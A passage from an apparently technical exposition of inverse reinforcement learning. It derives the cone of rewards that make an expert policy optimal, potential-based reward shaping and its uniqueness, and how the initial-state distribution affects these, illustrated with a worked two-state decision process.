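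|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3/2 | 1/2 | yes |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes |
| (0, −1, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | no |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The reward for staying at x and the reward for being at x give the expert the same values. They differ only in the loss from moving away from x. The reward (0, −1, −1, 0) consists entirely of losses, and the constant reward lies in U.

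In the inverse reinforcement learning literature, this decomposition is known as the explicit form of the feasible reward set. It comes from the 2021 paper by Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues that introduced the set. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, write it as

r = −B̄ζ + (E − γP)V,

where ζ is any nonnegative vector and the operator B̄ sets its entries to zero for the actions the expert takes. B̄ζ is therefore the A of the formula above. They require optimality from every state, so the zeros depend on the expert's policy and not on which states it visits. They also restrict rewards to values between 0 and 1, and then no entry of V or ζ needs to be larger than 1/(1 − γ) in absolute value. In the two-state example this bound is 2, and the reward (1, 0, 0, 0) reaches it with V(x) = 2.

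Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with the implicit description in Ng and Russell's work, which states what must hold for the expert's policy but does not construct the rewards. They carry both descriptions over to processes that end after H steps and have no discounting. Values, rewards and losses then depend on the step h, and the explicit form should be

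r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) − A_h(s, a),

with V equal to zero after the last step. One version of their lemma has a plus sign before the next-step value. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the lemma with a minus sign, and the Bellman equation confirms that the minus is correct.

A two-step version of the example shows why the sign matters. Let V₁ be 0 in both states, let V₂ be 0 at x and 1 at y, and let all the losses be 0. With the plus sign, moving from x to y at the first step gives a reward of 1, and either action at y then gives another 1. The expert stays at x and gets a total of 0, so it is not optimal. With the minus sign, the move gives a reward of −1, which the reward of 1 at y cancels. Both routes then total 0, so the expert is optimal, though tied.

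The letter A can also cause confusion. Many papers use it for the advantage function, which is never positive for an optimal policy. In the explicit form of Lindner and colleagues, A is nonnegative and the advantage is −A.

### One inequality for each unused action

The formula is convenient for producing rewards that fit the expert. To test a given reward, it is easier to eliminate V. Let r_π be the vector of rewards for the expert's own actions and P_π the matrix of its transition probabilities. The Bellman equation gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹r_π. For any other action a, with rewards r_a and transition matrix P_a, the condition that the losses are not negative becomes

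(I − γP_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π ≥ r_a.

There is one inequality for each state and each action that the expert does not take there. In the two-state example, the loss from moving at x is V(x) − r(x, move) − ½V(y), and the loss from staying at y is ½V(y) − r(y, stay). Substituting the expert's values and multiplying by 2 gives

3r(x, stay) ≥ 2r(x, move) + r(y, move)

r(x, stay) + r(y, move) ≥ 2r(y, stay).

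These two inequalities describe the whole cone. The reward (1, 0, 0, 0) satisfies both strictly, since 3 > 0 and 1 > 0. The reward (0, 0, 0, 1) satisfies the inequality for staying at y but not the one for moving at x, which would require 0 ≥ 1.

The inequalities have a simple interpretation. We can assign any numbers at all to the expert's own actions. Those numbers determine V, and V sets a ceiling on the reward of every other action:

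r(x, move) ≤ (3r(x, stay) − r(y, move))/2

r(y, stay) ≤ (r(x, stay) + r(y, move))/2.

Suppose, for instance, that staying at x has reward −10 and moving at y has reward −100. The expert is still optimal if the reward is at most −55 for staying at y and at most 35 for moving at x. The second bound is positive because moving to y leaves the agent with two actions that both have large negative rewards, and this later loss offsets a reward of up to 35 for the move. So from the expert's behaviour alone, we can infer only how its actions compare with the alternatives, not how much it likes them.

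### Comparing the expert with its neighbours

The derivation of the cone also gives the shortfall of any other policy. Subtracting the expression for r · μ from the one for r · μE leaves

r · μE − r · μ = A · μ.

A policy's shortfall is the sum of its losses from deviating, each weighted by how often the policy makes that deviation. The next table applies this to the other three vertices of the quadrilateral. Its last column gives the shortfall for the reward (1, 0, 0, 0), whose losses are 3/2 for moving at x and 1/2 for staying at y.

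| Policy | Shortfall | For (1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| stay/stay | 1/2 · A(y, stay) | 1/4 |
| move/move | 1/2 · A(x, move) | 3/4 |
| move/stay | 1/4 · A(x, move) + 3/4 · A(y, stay) | 3/4 |

Stay/stay and move/move each differ from the expert in one state, so an edge of the polytope joins each of them to the expert. Each shortfall contains only one loss, and requiring that loss to be nonnegative gives one of the two inequalities above. We can check this for stay/stay by subtracting its occupancy measure from the expert's. The difference is (1/4, 0, −1/2, 1/4), and its inner product with r is nonnegative exactly when r(x, stay) + r(y, move) ≥ 2r(y, stay).

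Comparing the expert's policy with move/stay, at the opposite corner, gives 3r(x, stay) + r(y, move) ≥ r(x, move) + 3r(y, stay). This is a weighted sum of the other two inequalities, so it excludes no further rewards.

In general, if no change to the expert's action in a single state improves its policy, no other policy is better. In the process with 20 states and two actions, there are only 20 such changes, so the cone has 20 inequalities.

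Poiani and colleagues use the same relation to learn from a second agent that is known to be slightly worse than the expert. Suppose this agent follows stay/stay and its value is at most ξ below the expert's in every state. Starting from y, it loses A(y, stay) at every step, for a discounted total of 2A(y, stay) when γ = 1/2. So A(y, stay) ≤ ξ/2, a bound the observer could not get from the expert's behaviour alone. The loss from moving at x remains unbounded because neither agent moves there. As they point out, a second agent is informative only where it takes actions that the expert avoids.

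### Rewards that depend on the state alone

Ng and Russell's condition from the first section is a special case of these inequalities. If the reward is a function R of the state, then r_π and r_a are both equal to R. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the short derivation. The expert's action must maximise R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) over the actions, and R(s) is the same for all of them. What remains for each other action is P_πV ≥ P_aV, provided γ > 0. Substituting V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives

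(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

State rewards form an |S|-dimensional subspace of reward space, and the condition describes the intersection of this subspace with the cone. In the two-state example, state rewards are the vectors (R(x), R(x), R(y), R(y)). The inequality for moving at x becomes 3R(x) ≥ 2R(x) + R(y), and the one for staying at y becomes R(x) + R(y) ≥ 2R(y). Both reduce to R(x) ≥ R(y), as in the first section.

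The slice of state rewards can be much smaller than the cone. If an expert moves in both states, a reward of −1 for staying and 0 for moving makes its policy the only optimal one. With state rewards, however, moving at x is optimal only if V(y) ≥ V(x), and moving at y is optimal only if V(x) ≥ V(y). The two values must therefore be equal, which happens only if R(x) = R(y). So the only state rewards that fit are constant, and they make every policy optimal. An observer who assumes state rewards would conclude only that the expert has no preference between the states, even though it may dislike staying put.

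Similarly, when two actions in a state have the same transition probabilities, the inequality between them becomes 0 ≥ 0 for every state reward, so no state reward can explain why the expert takes one and not the other.

### The dimensions of the cone

The pair (V, A) works as a set of coordinates for reward space. V consists of |S| numbers that can be anything. A consists of |S|(|A| − 1) numbers, where |A| is the number of actions, and each of them must be at least zero for the reward to be in the cone. Together they make up

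|S| + |S|(|A| − 1) = |S||A|

coordinates, the full dimension of reward space. In the two-state example there are two free directions and two one-sided ones. With 20 states and ten actions there would be 20 free directions and 180 one-sided ones.

The cone therefore has an interior, which consists of the rewards for which every deviation has a strictly positive loss. Any small enough change to such a reward leaves the expert optimal. For any reward in the cone, lowering the reward of an unused action keeps the expert optimal, but raising it far enough does not. Moving along U in either direction also keeps the expert optimal, because it doesn't change any of the losses.

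Rewards r(s, a, s′) that also depend on the next state have more free directions. Only their averages over the next state matter, so adding a reward whose averages are all zero doesn't change any policy's expected return. These zero-average rewards form a subspace of dimension |S||A|(|S| − 1), because a reward has |S|²|A| entries and |S||A| independent averages must be zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive the same description but print the dimension as |S|(|S||A| − 1), which is too large if there is more than one action. For the two-state example, their expression gives 6 instead of 4. The four free numbers are the rewards for transitions that never happen, such as choosing to stay at x but ending up at y.

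### Testing whether a reward belongs to the cone

If the observer knows the expert's policy, testing a reward takes only the solution of |S| linear equations for V and a check of the inequalities. Kim and colleagues give another test, which uses the occupancy measure directly. A reward r makes the expert optimal from μ0 if and only if there is a vector v with

(E − γP)v ≥ r and (1 − γ) μ0 · v = r · μE.

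In other words, the expert must reach the ceiling that v sets. To find out whether such a v exists, we can solve the linear program

minimise (1 − γ) μ0 · v − r · μE subject to (E − γP)v ≥ r.

The linear program has |S| variables and |S||A| inequalities. If its minimum is zero, r is in the cone. If the minimum is positive, it equals 1 − γ times the difference between the optimal return and the expert's return.

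For the reward (0, 0, 0, 1), the lowest upper bound comes from v = (2/3, 4/3), the values of going back and forth between x and y. Half the average of these values is 1/2, while r · μE = 1/4. The minimum is therefore 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and because it isn't zero, the reward is not in the cone. Dividing by 1 − γ = 1/2 shows that the expert's expected return is 1/2 below the optimum. Averaged over the two starting states, going back and forth earns 1 and the expert earns 1/2.

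The linear program is most useful when the reward is unknown. Its conditions are linear in r and v together, so an observer can treat both as variables and search the whole cone at once, without computing V for each candidate reward. The observer can add other linear constraints, such as bounds on the rewards or a requirement that they depend only on the state. The test also works for experts that randomise.

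Inverse optimisation arrives at the same description from the general theory of linear programs. Chan and colleagues write the original problem as minimising θ · x subject to Gx ≥ b (the letter G replaces their A here). An objective θ makes an observed solution x̂ optimal if and only if there is a vector λ ≥ 0 with

Gᵀλ = θ and λ · (Gx̂ − b) = 0.

To apply this to a decision process, we set x̂ = μE and θ = −r, because maximising the return is the same as minimising its negative. The constraints are μ(s, a) ≥ 0 and the flow equations, each split into two opposite inequalities. The entry of λ for each constraint μ(s, a) ≥ 0 is the loss A(s, a). Each flow equation has two entries, whose difference is V(s) or −V(s), depending on the order of subtraction. The equation Gᵀλ = θ then becomes −r = A − (E − γP)V, which is the formula for the cone with all signs reversed. The condition on λ becomes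 A · μE = 0, so the losses are zero on the expert's actions.

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026), a survey of optimisation models, lists Ng and Russell's method as a case of inverse optimisation, with the Bellman inequalities as its constraints. Chan and colleagues note that one can replace the condition λ · (Gx̂ − b) = 0 by requiring the two programs to have equal values, θ · x̂ = λ · b, which is the form Kim and colleagues use. Both versions describe the same set of objectives, but when the data are noisy and no objective fits them exactly, they can lead to different measures of how badly an objective fits.

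## Why does potential-based shaping follow from flow conservation?

The cone at the expert's occupancy measure contains the whole subspace U of rewards (E − γP)φ, where φ is any function of the state. For the pair (s, a), such a reward is

φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) φ(s′).

This reward gives the agent φ(s) for being in s and subtracts γφ(s′) for landing in s′. Designers in reinforcement learning already added such rewards to help agents learn faster. This is called potential-based shaping, and φ is the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that it preserves the optimal policies. They use a potential with the opposite sign, Φ = −φ, so their shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

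### Bonuses that change no comparison

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide an agent, and it can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's account of teaching an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen reduces the problem to a row of states in which every step has a reward of −1 and every step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then give a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. If a step back also loses 3, the total for the round trip is −2, the same as without the bonuses.

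The same thing can happen in the two-state example. With the reward (1, 0, 0, 0), the expert's policy is best. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 4 for moving from y to x, to get the agent to x sooner. The reward is now (1, 0, 0, 4), and the expert's normalised return r · μ is 3/4 + 1 = 7/4. The move/move policy has a return of 2, so the agent does better by going back and forth.

The potential φ = (0, 4) has the shaping vector (0, −2, 2, 4), which includes the same bonus of 4 for moving away from y but also gives a reward of −2 for moving away from x and 2 for staying at y. Adding this vector to the reward (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (1, −2, 2, 4). The normalised returns are then 3/2 for stay/stay, 7/4 for the expert, and 1 for each of the other two deterministic policies. Each is 1 higher than under (1, 0, 0, 0), so the expert is still the best.

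This works for every potential, every process and every policy. With no losses to subtract, the calculation behind the formula for the cone takes one line:

(E − γP)φ · μ = φ · (E − γP)ᵀμ = (1 − γ) μ0 · φ.

By flow conservation, shaping adds the same amount to every policy's normalised return, namely (1 − γ) times the mean of φ under μ0.

In terms of visits, the agent collects φ(s) at every visit to s and pays φ(s), discounted by one step, for every arrival there. Since visits equal starts plus discounted arrivals, the payments cancel except at the starts. We can also see this in a single run s₀, s₁, s₂, … if the agent pays for the state it actually reaches:

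[φ(s₀) − γφ(s₁)] + γ[φ(s₁) − γφ(s₂)] + γ²[φ(s₂) − γφ(s₃)] + … = φ(s₀).

Averaged over the starting state, the shift in expected return is μ0 · φ. Skalse and colleagues state the same result with the opposite sign for the potential.

For φ = (2, 0), the shaping vector is (1, 2, 0, −1). The formula gives a shift of ½ · (½ · 2 + ½ · 0) = 1/2, which matches the shift at each of the four vertices of the quadrilateral.

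| Policy | Occupancy measure | Inner product with (1, 2, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| stay/stay | (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 |
| the expert | (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4) | 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 |
| move/move | (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| move/stay | (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0) | 1/2 |

If a vector has the same inner product with every point of M, it is perpendicular to the difference between any two of those points. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe U as a subspace perpendicular to the set of occupancy measures in this sense. Adding a vector from U to the reward doesn't change the gap in return between any two policies, including the gap between a policy and the optimum. Because U is perpendicular to these differences, it also lies in the normal cone at every point of M, whoever the expert is.

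In the coordinates of the previous section, shaping replaces the expert's values V with V + φ and leaves the losses A unchanged. Klassen derives the corresponding shift of the optimal values from the Bellman equation and points out that a potential that cancels the optimal values makes learning easy. For the reward (1, 0, 0, 0), the optimal values are (2, 1), so the potential that cancels them is (−2, −1), and the shaped reward is (0, −3/2, −1/2, 0). Only the losses remain, so the agent can find the best action in each state by looking at the immediate reward.

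A designer usually does not know the optimal values but may be able to guess them. In one of the grid worlds on the slides, each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. A reasonable estimate of a state's value is minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. Shaping with a poor guess may not help the agent learn, but it cannot change which policies are optimal.

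### Why nothing else is safe for every reward

Suppose the transitions are fixed and the process can reach every state. If adding a fixed reward F leaves the optimal policies from μ0 unchanged for every original reward, then F must lie in U.

Every policy is optimal for the zero reward. Adding F must preserve this, so every policy is also optimal for F alone. This means F · μ has the same value for every μ in M, so F is perpendicular to the difference between any two points of M.

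When the process can reach every state, M has the full dimension that the flow constraints allow, so these differences span all directions d with (E − γP)ᵀd = 0. F is therefore perpendicular to every such d. By a standard result in linear algebra, the vectors with this property are exactly those of the form (E − γP)φ, so F has this form. If the process cannot reach some states, M spans fewer directions and more changes are safe.

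The potential is the value function of F under any policy. For F = (1, 2, 0, −1), an agent that always stays gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 from x and 0 from y, which recovers φ = (2, 0). An agent that always moves gets the same values from different rewards. No other potential gives this F, since the flow equations are independent.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) starts from the same observation about the zero reward and shows that several apparently different requirements on F are equivalent. If adding F preserves the set of optimal policies for every reward, it also preserves the ranking of all policies. So if F must work for every original reward, a designer who cares only about the optimal policies has no more freedom in choosing F than one who cares about the whole ranking.

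Many more changes are allowed if they only have to preserve the optimal policies of one particular reward. The rewards (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) have the same optimal policy, although their difference (0, 1, 0, 0) is not in U. Adding that difference to the zero reward would make move/move the only optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues describe all the changes that preserve the optimal actions of a given reward. The new reward can have any values V and any positive losses for the actions that were not optimal, but the losses of the optimal actions must stay zero. When only the expert's policy is optimal, these changes can produce every other reward in the interior of that policy's cone.

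### Known and unknown transitions

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. They write in their abstract that any other transformation may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the process. As Jenner and colleagues explain, the theorem applies to a designer who knows nothing about the transitions, so the added reward F(s, a, s′) has to preserve the optimal policies under every transition law as well as for every original reward. Under this stronger requirement, F(s, a, s′) must equal φ(s) − γφ(s′) for every combination of state, action and next state, even those that never occur in the actual process. When the transitions are fixed, as in the argument above, only the average of F over the next state must equal the average of φ(s) − γφ(s′).

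Suppose F is 1 when the agent chooses to stay at x but ends up at y, and 0 otherwise. Staying never fails in the two-state process, so F is harmless there. If staying sometimes failed, an agent might choose to stay at x in the hope of failing and getting the reward. F is therefore safe for a designer who knows that staying always works, but it does not meet the condition of the 1999 theorem.

Most designers are somewhere in between. Someone who builds a grid world may not know where the walls are or how noisy the moves will be, but knows that the agent cannot jump across the grid. Jenner and colleagues represent such knowledge with a transition graph, which lists the transitions that may be possible and rules out all others. They prove that potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition if the graph has "distinguishing actions", meaning that whenever a state has possible transitions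 to two different next states, the graph allows them under two different actions. The agent can then choose between those next states in some process compatible with the graph.

The proof compares two infinite trajectories from the same state, under transitions that let an agent follow either one with certainty. Every policy must be optimal for F, so both trajectories have the same return. The return of F therefore depends only on the first state, and this function of the state is the potential.

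The condition on actions is needed. If every state had only one action, which could lead to either of two states, there would be only one policy, and any F would be safe, whether or not it came from a potential. The two-state example satisfies the condition even if the graph lists only its four actual transitions, because staying and moving lead to different states. Only one transition law fits that graph, so the theorem of Jenner and colleagues also covers known transitions here.

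### Constants, scaling and terminal states

Constant rewards belong to U. If the potential is c/(1 − γ) in every state, the shaping reward at each step is c/(1 − γ) − γc/(1 − γ) = c. In the two-state example, φ = (2, 2) gives the reward (1, 1, 1, 1). Constant rewards form only a line in U, whose dimension is the number of states, so most shaping rewards are not constant.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number also preserves its optimal policies, but it is not shaping, because it scales the differences in return between policies, which shaping leaves unchanged. The vector it adds also depends on the original reward. Doubling (1, 0, 0, 0) adds (1, 0, 0, 0), which preserves the optimal policies for that reward. Adding the same vector to (0, 0, 0, 1) changes the best policy from move/move to the expert's. The converse is about adding the same F to every reward, so scaling does not contradict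 it. Ng and colleagues accordingly list positive linear transformations separately from shaping.

Shaping can change the optimal policy when the process can end. Suppose that y is now a terminal state, so the process stops when the agent arrives there. The reward is 0 for staying at x and 1 for moving to y, and γ is still 1/2. The agent should move at once, for a return of 1. Shaping with φ(x) = 0 and φ(y) = 4 changes the reward for moving to 1 − ½ · 4 = −1 but leaves the reward for staying at 0, so the agent will never leave x.

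The calculation for a single run shows what went wrong. If the process stops after T steps, the sum of the shaping rewards is

φ(s₀) − γᵀφ(s_T),

where γᵀ is γ to the power T. The second term depends on when the process ends, and possibly on where, both of which the agent can influence. Setting the potential to zero in every terminal state removes the term.

We could also let the process continue at y forever. The shaping reward there would be 4 − ½ · 4 = 2 per step, worth 4 in total and 2 after discounting to the moment of the move. The return from moving would then be −1 + 2 = 1 again. But Skalse and colleagues define a terminal state as one that the agent cannot leave and in which every reward is zero. The shaping reward there is zero only if the potential is zero, so their definition of shaping requires terminal states to have zero potential.

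When the process can end, adding a constant reward at each step can therefore change which policies are optimal. The potential must be zero in terminal states, which rules out a nonzero constant potential, and a reward of −1 per step until the end encourages the agent to finish sooner.

If γ = 1 and every policy is certain to reach the same terminal state, that state's potential does not have to be zero. The sum is then φ(s₀) minus the terminal state's potential, and this difference is the same for every policy. The terminal potential must be zero only if each state's value is to shift by exactly φ(s). In Klassen's row of states, the goal has the same potential as the state before it, Φ = 9, so the reward of 100 for the last step is unchanged.

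### Rewards that depend on the next state

As the previous section noted, only the averages of a reward r(s, a, s′) over the next state affect expected returns. Skalse and colleagues call any change that preserves all of these averages S′-redistribution. In the two-state example, such a change can alter only the rewards of impossible transitions.

In a noisier process, it can change rewards that the agent actually receives. Suppose that trying to stay at x succeeds three quarters of the time and otherwise takes the agent to y. A designer could add 1 to the reward for each success and subtract 3 for each failure. Returns would rise in lucky runs and fall in unlucky ones, but the expected change is ¾ · 1 − ¼ · 3 = 0, so the expected value of every action in every state would stay the same.

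Shaping has the opposite pattern. It shifts the expected value of every action in s by φ(s), but it changes the return of every run from the same starting state by the same amount, whichever transitions occur. The two kinds of change overlap only in the zero vector, since a shaping reward whose averages are all zero satisfies (E − γP)φ = 0, whose only solution is φ = 0.

Together, redistribution and shaping account for every change to the reward that doesn't affect how policies compare. In the two-state example, a next-state reward consists of eight numbers. Redistribution can change it in four independent directions, and shaping in two more. That leaves two directions that affect the comparison, matching the dimension of M.

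If rewards may depend only on s and a, redistribution is no longer possible. Skalse and colleagues remark that this also restricts shaping, because φ(s) − γφ(s′) may depend on the next state. But if only expected returns matter, every potential remains available, because we can replace this shaping reward with its average over s′, which is the corresponding entry of (E − γP)φ.

Requiring rewards to depend on the state alone is a more serious restriction. In the two-state example, the shaping reward at x is φ(x) − ½φ(x) for staying and φ(x) − ½φ(y) for moving. These are equal only if φ(x) = φ(y), so the only shaping rewards left are the constants.

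Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that analyses miss important structure when they exclude rewards that depend on the next state. In a single known environment, averaging these rewards over next states loses little, because redistributing reward among next states without changing the average has no effect on expected returns. The redistribution matters when the transition probabilities change, because the averages change with them.

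### Shaping as a gradient

The word "potential" comes from physics. The work done against gravity in carrying a weight from one place to another depends only on the two end points, because gravity is the gradient of a potential. Jenner and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculus for decision processes. They treat states as the nodes of a graph and possible transitions as its edges, and define the gradient of a potential Φ as the function

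(grad Φ)(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on the edges. This is the usual gradient on a graph with a discount factor in the first term, and for Φ = −φ it is the shaping reward. The counterpart of a line integral is the discounted return along a trajectory. A reward is conservative if all infinite trajectories from the same state have the same return, and Jenner and colleagues prove that the conservative rewards are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials. In a finite process every potential is bounded.

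They also define a curl, which measures how far a reward is from being conservative. The curl is the difference between the returns of two trajectories of two steps each that share a first state and a last state, and it is zero for shaping rewards.

In the two-state example, the curl has a familiar meaning. From x, the agent can be back at x after two steps either by staying twice or by moving twice. The difference between the returns is

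r(x, stay) + ½ r(x, stay) − r(x, move) − ½ r(y, move),

which is the expert's loss from moving at x. From y, the agent can reach x in two steps by moving and then staying, or by staying and then moving. The difference there is

r(y, move) + ½ r(x, stay) − r(y, stay) − ½ r(y, move),

which is the loss from staying at y. Here, therefore, the cone consists of the rewards for which both of these curls are nonnegative, and U consists of those for which both are zero. This neat match depends on the fact that, in this process, the expert arrives at the same state at the same time with or without the deviation. In most processes a single deviation can have effects that last longer than two steps.

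All rewards that differ only by shaping form a class, and it is often convenient to have one representative for each. To pick one, Jenner and colleagues give each possible transition t a positive weight w(t) and define the inner product of two rewards as

⟨R, Q⟩ = Σ w(t) R(t) Q(t).

They use a similar inner product for potentials, with a positive weight ν(s) for each state. The divergence is then minus the adjoint of the gradient, so ⟨R, grad Φ⟩ = −⟨div R, Φ⟩ for every reward R and potential Φ. The divergence at s is the sum of w(t)R(t) over the transitions t out of s, minus γ times the same sum over the transitions into s, all divided by ν(s).

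Divergence-free rewards are perpendicular to all shaping rewards in this inner product. Every reward is therefore the sum of a divergence-free reward and a shaping reward in exactly one way, so each class contains exactly one divergence-free reward. This reward has the smallest weighted norm √⟨R, R⟩ in its class.

In the two-state example with all weights equal to 1, the representative of (1, 0, 0, 0) is (0.7, −0.4, −0.2, −0.1). At x, the rewards of the outgoing transitions sum to 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The rewards of the incoming transitions, staying at x and moving at y, sum to 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, which the discount halves to 0.3, so the divergence at x is zero. At y the sums are −0.3 and −0.6, so the divergence is zero there too. The representative therefore satisfies the flow-conservation equations with the reward in place of the occupancy measure and the start term set to zero. The solutions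 of these equations are the directions within the plane of the quadrilateral, so the representative is the part of the reward parallel to M.

The representative is unique only once we have chosen the transition weights. If staying at x has weight 7 and the other three transitions have weight 1, the same reward has the representative (0.25, −1, −0.5, −0.25). It explains the expert equally well, with the same losses of 3/2 and 1/2. The state weights ν don't affect the representative, because they only rescale the divergence at each state.

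Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the ordinary dot product on state-action rewards, which means setting every w(t) to 1 in the two-state example. They measure the distance between two rewards by the length of their difference after removing the component in U. This distance is zero between (1, 0, 0, 0) and its shaped version (2, 2, 0, −1), although the Euclidean distance between them is √6, or about 2.45.

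## What changes when the initial-state distribution changes?

The initial-state distribution μ0 enters the flow-conservation constraints only on the right-hand side, as (1 − γ)μ0. Changing μ0 moves the occupancy polytope M to a parallel affine subspace and can change its shape. The subspace U of shaping rewards stays the same, because the vectors (E − γP)φ depend only on the transitions and the discount factor. Shaping therefore preserves the optimal policies for any μ0, although μ0 determines how much a given shaping reward shifts the returns. μ0 affects the set of rewards that make the expert optimal only by helping to determine which states the expert visits.

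### How far shaping shifts the returns

Shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the mean of φ under μ0. In the two-state process, the potential φ = (2, 0) therefore adds 2 if the process always starts at x, 1 if it starts at x or y with equal probability, and 0 if it always starts at y.

The shift does not affect which policy is best, but it matters if the size of the return is itself meaningful, such as when it represents a profit. To leave every policy's expected return unchanged, the potential must have mean zero under μ0. With the even start, φ = (1, −1) meets this condition. Its shaping vector is (1/2, 3/2, −1/2, −3/2), which has zero inner product with each of the four vertices of the quadrilateral. If the process can reach every state, no other change to r(s, a) preserves all expected returns. A change that preserves them shifts every policy's return by the same amount, zero,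 so it must lie in U and its potential must have mean zero under μ0.

This potential still changes the returns of single runs, adding 1 to those that start at x and subtracting 1 from those that start at y. To preserve the return of every run, the potential must be zero in every possible initial state. Skalse and colleagues call such potentials zero-initial. They prove that the returns of all possible runs from the initial states determine the reward up to zero-initial shaping and arbitrary changes to the rewards of unreachable transitions.

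The proof starts with two rewards that give equal returns on every run from an initial state. For any reachable state s, we fix an n-step path to s from an initial state and vary the continuation. The complete runs have equal returns under the two rewards, so subtracting the first n steps and dividing by γⁿ shows that the two rewards' returns from s onwards differ by the same amount for every continuation. This amount depends only on s, so it defines a potential. At an initial state we can take n = 0, so the potential there is zero.

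In the two-state example with the even start, both states are initial, so only φ = 0 qualifies and the returns of all runs determine the reward completely. If the process always starts at x, any potential (0, c) qualifies. For c = 2, the shaping vector is (0, −1, 1, 2). An agent that moves to y loses 1 immediately, then gains a total of 2 from y onward, whatever it does there. The discount halves this gain to 1, cancelling the loss.

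Skalse and colleagues also consider potentials that have the same value k in every initial state, which they call k-initial. These potentials shift the return of every run by the same constant, so the difference between any two returns stays the same. The shift remains undetectable when a person compares pairs of runs and errs more often the closer the two returns are, because the error rates depend only on that difference.

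Other potentials do affect such comparisons. Under the reward (1, 0, 0, 0), the expert's return is 2 when it starts from x and 1 when it starts from y. Shaping with φ = (0, 2) raises the return from y to 3, which reverses the order of the two runs. Comparing policies cannot reveal this change, because a policy does not determine where the process starts.

### Why only the zeros of the occupancy measure matter

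The formula for the cone at the expert's occupancy measure μE was

r = (E − γP)V − A, with A ≥ 0 and A(s, a) = 0 wherever μE(s, a) > 0.

The formula holds even without our assumption that the expert visits every state, because the derivation used only complementary slackness and flow conservation. Since the formula does not contain μ0, two initial-state distributions give the same cone whenever the expert's occupancy measure is zero at the same state-action pairs under both.

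Kim and colleagues' membership test includes μ0 because the expert's return must equal the upper bound (1 − γ) μ0 · v. But by complementary slackness, this only requires (E − γP)v − r to be zero wherever μE is positive, so the sizes of the positive entries of μE do not matter.

If μ0 has full support, every policy visits every state, so μE(s, a) is zero exactly when the expert never takes action a in s. For any policy, then, the policy alone determines which entries of its occupancy measure are zero. Each face of M corresponds to a set of allowed state-action pairs, and its normal cone consists of U plus nonnegative combinations of −e(s, a) for the forbidden pairs. M therefore has the same normal fan (the collection of the normal cones of all its faces) for every initial-state distribution with full support.

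This fits the first section's observation that, when μ0 has full support, a policy is optimal from μ0 exactly when it is optimal from every state. Whether a state has starting probability 1/2 or 1/1000 makes no difference.

The polytope changes. Suppose the two-state process starts at x with probability 9/10. The expert's occupancy is then (0.95, 0, 0, 0.05), and that of stay/stay is (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0). Their difference is (0.05, 0, −0.1, 0.05), which is one fifth of the difference under the even start, (1/4, 0, −1/2, 1/4). The edge between the two vertices is shorter but points in the same direction, so it gives the same inequality. The other three edges also keep their directions.

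This independence holds only for exact optimality. If the observer allows the expert to be suboptimal by up to ε, as Kim and colleagues do for imperfect demonstrators, the probabilities in μ0 affect which rewards are feasible. For the reward (0, 0, 0, 1), the expert's expected return is 2/3 below the optimum from x and 1/3 below from y. If the process starts at x with probability p, the normalised shortfall is (1 + p)/6. With ε = 1/5, this reward is compatible with the expert's behaviour if p is at most 1/5, but not under the even start (p = 1/2), where the shortfall is 1/4.

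### From a quadrilateral to a triangle

As the probability of starting at y falls to zero, the edge between the expert and stay/stay shrinks to a point. An agent that starts at x and stays there never gets to y, so its occupancy is (1, 0, 0, 0) whatever it would do at y. The quadrilateral becomes a triangle with the vertices

- (1, 0, 0, 0), for the expert and stay/stay
- (0, 2/3, 0, 1/3), for move/move
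- (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0), for move/stay.

Two policies now share a vertex. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, remove such duplication by convention. They keep only regular policies, which they define as those that take action 1 in every state they never reach.

Comparing the expert with the other two vertices of the triangle gives the new cone:

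3r(x, stay) ≥ 2r(x, move) + r(y, move)

2r(x, stay) ≥ r(x, move) + r(y, stay).

The first inequality is unchanged. The second replaces r(x, stay) + r(y, move) ≥ 2r(y, stay), which compared the expert with stay/stay. In the quadrilateral, the new inequality corresponded to the edge between stay/stay and move/stay. When the expert and stay/stay merge into one vertex, that edge meets the expert's vertex.

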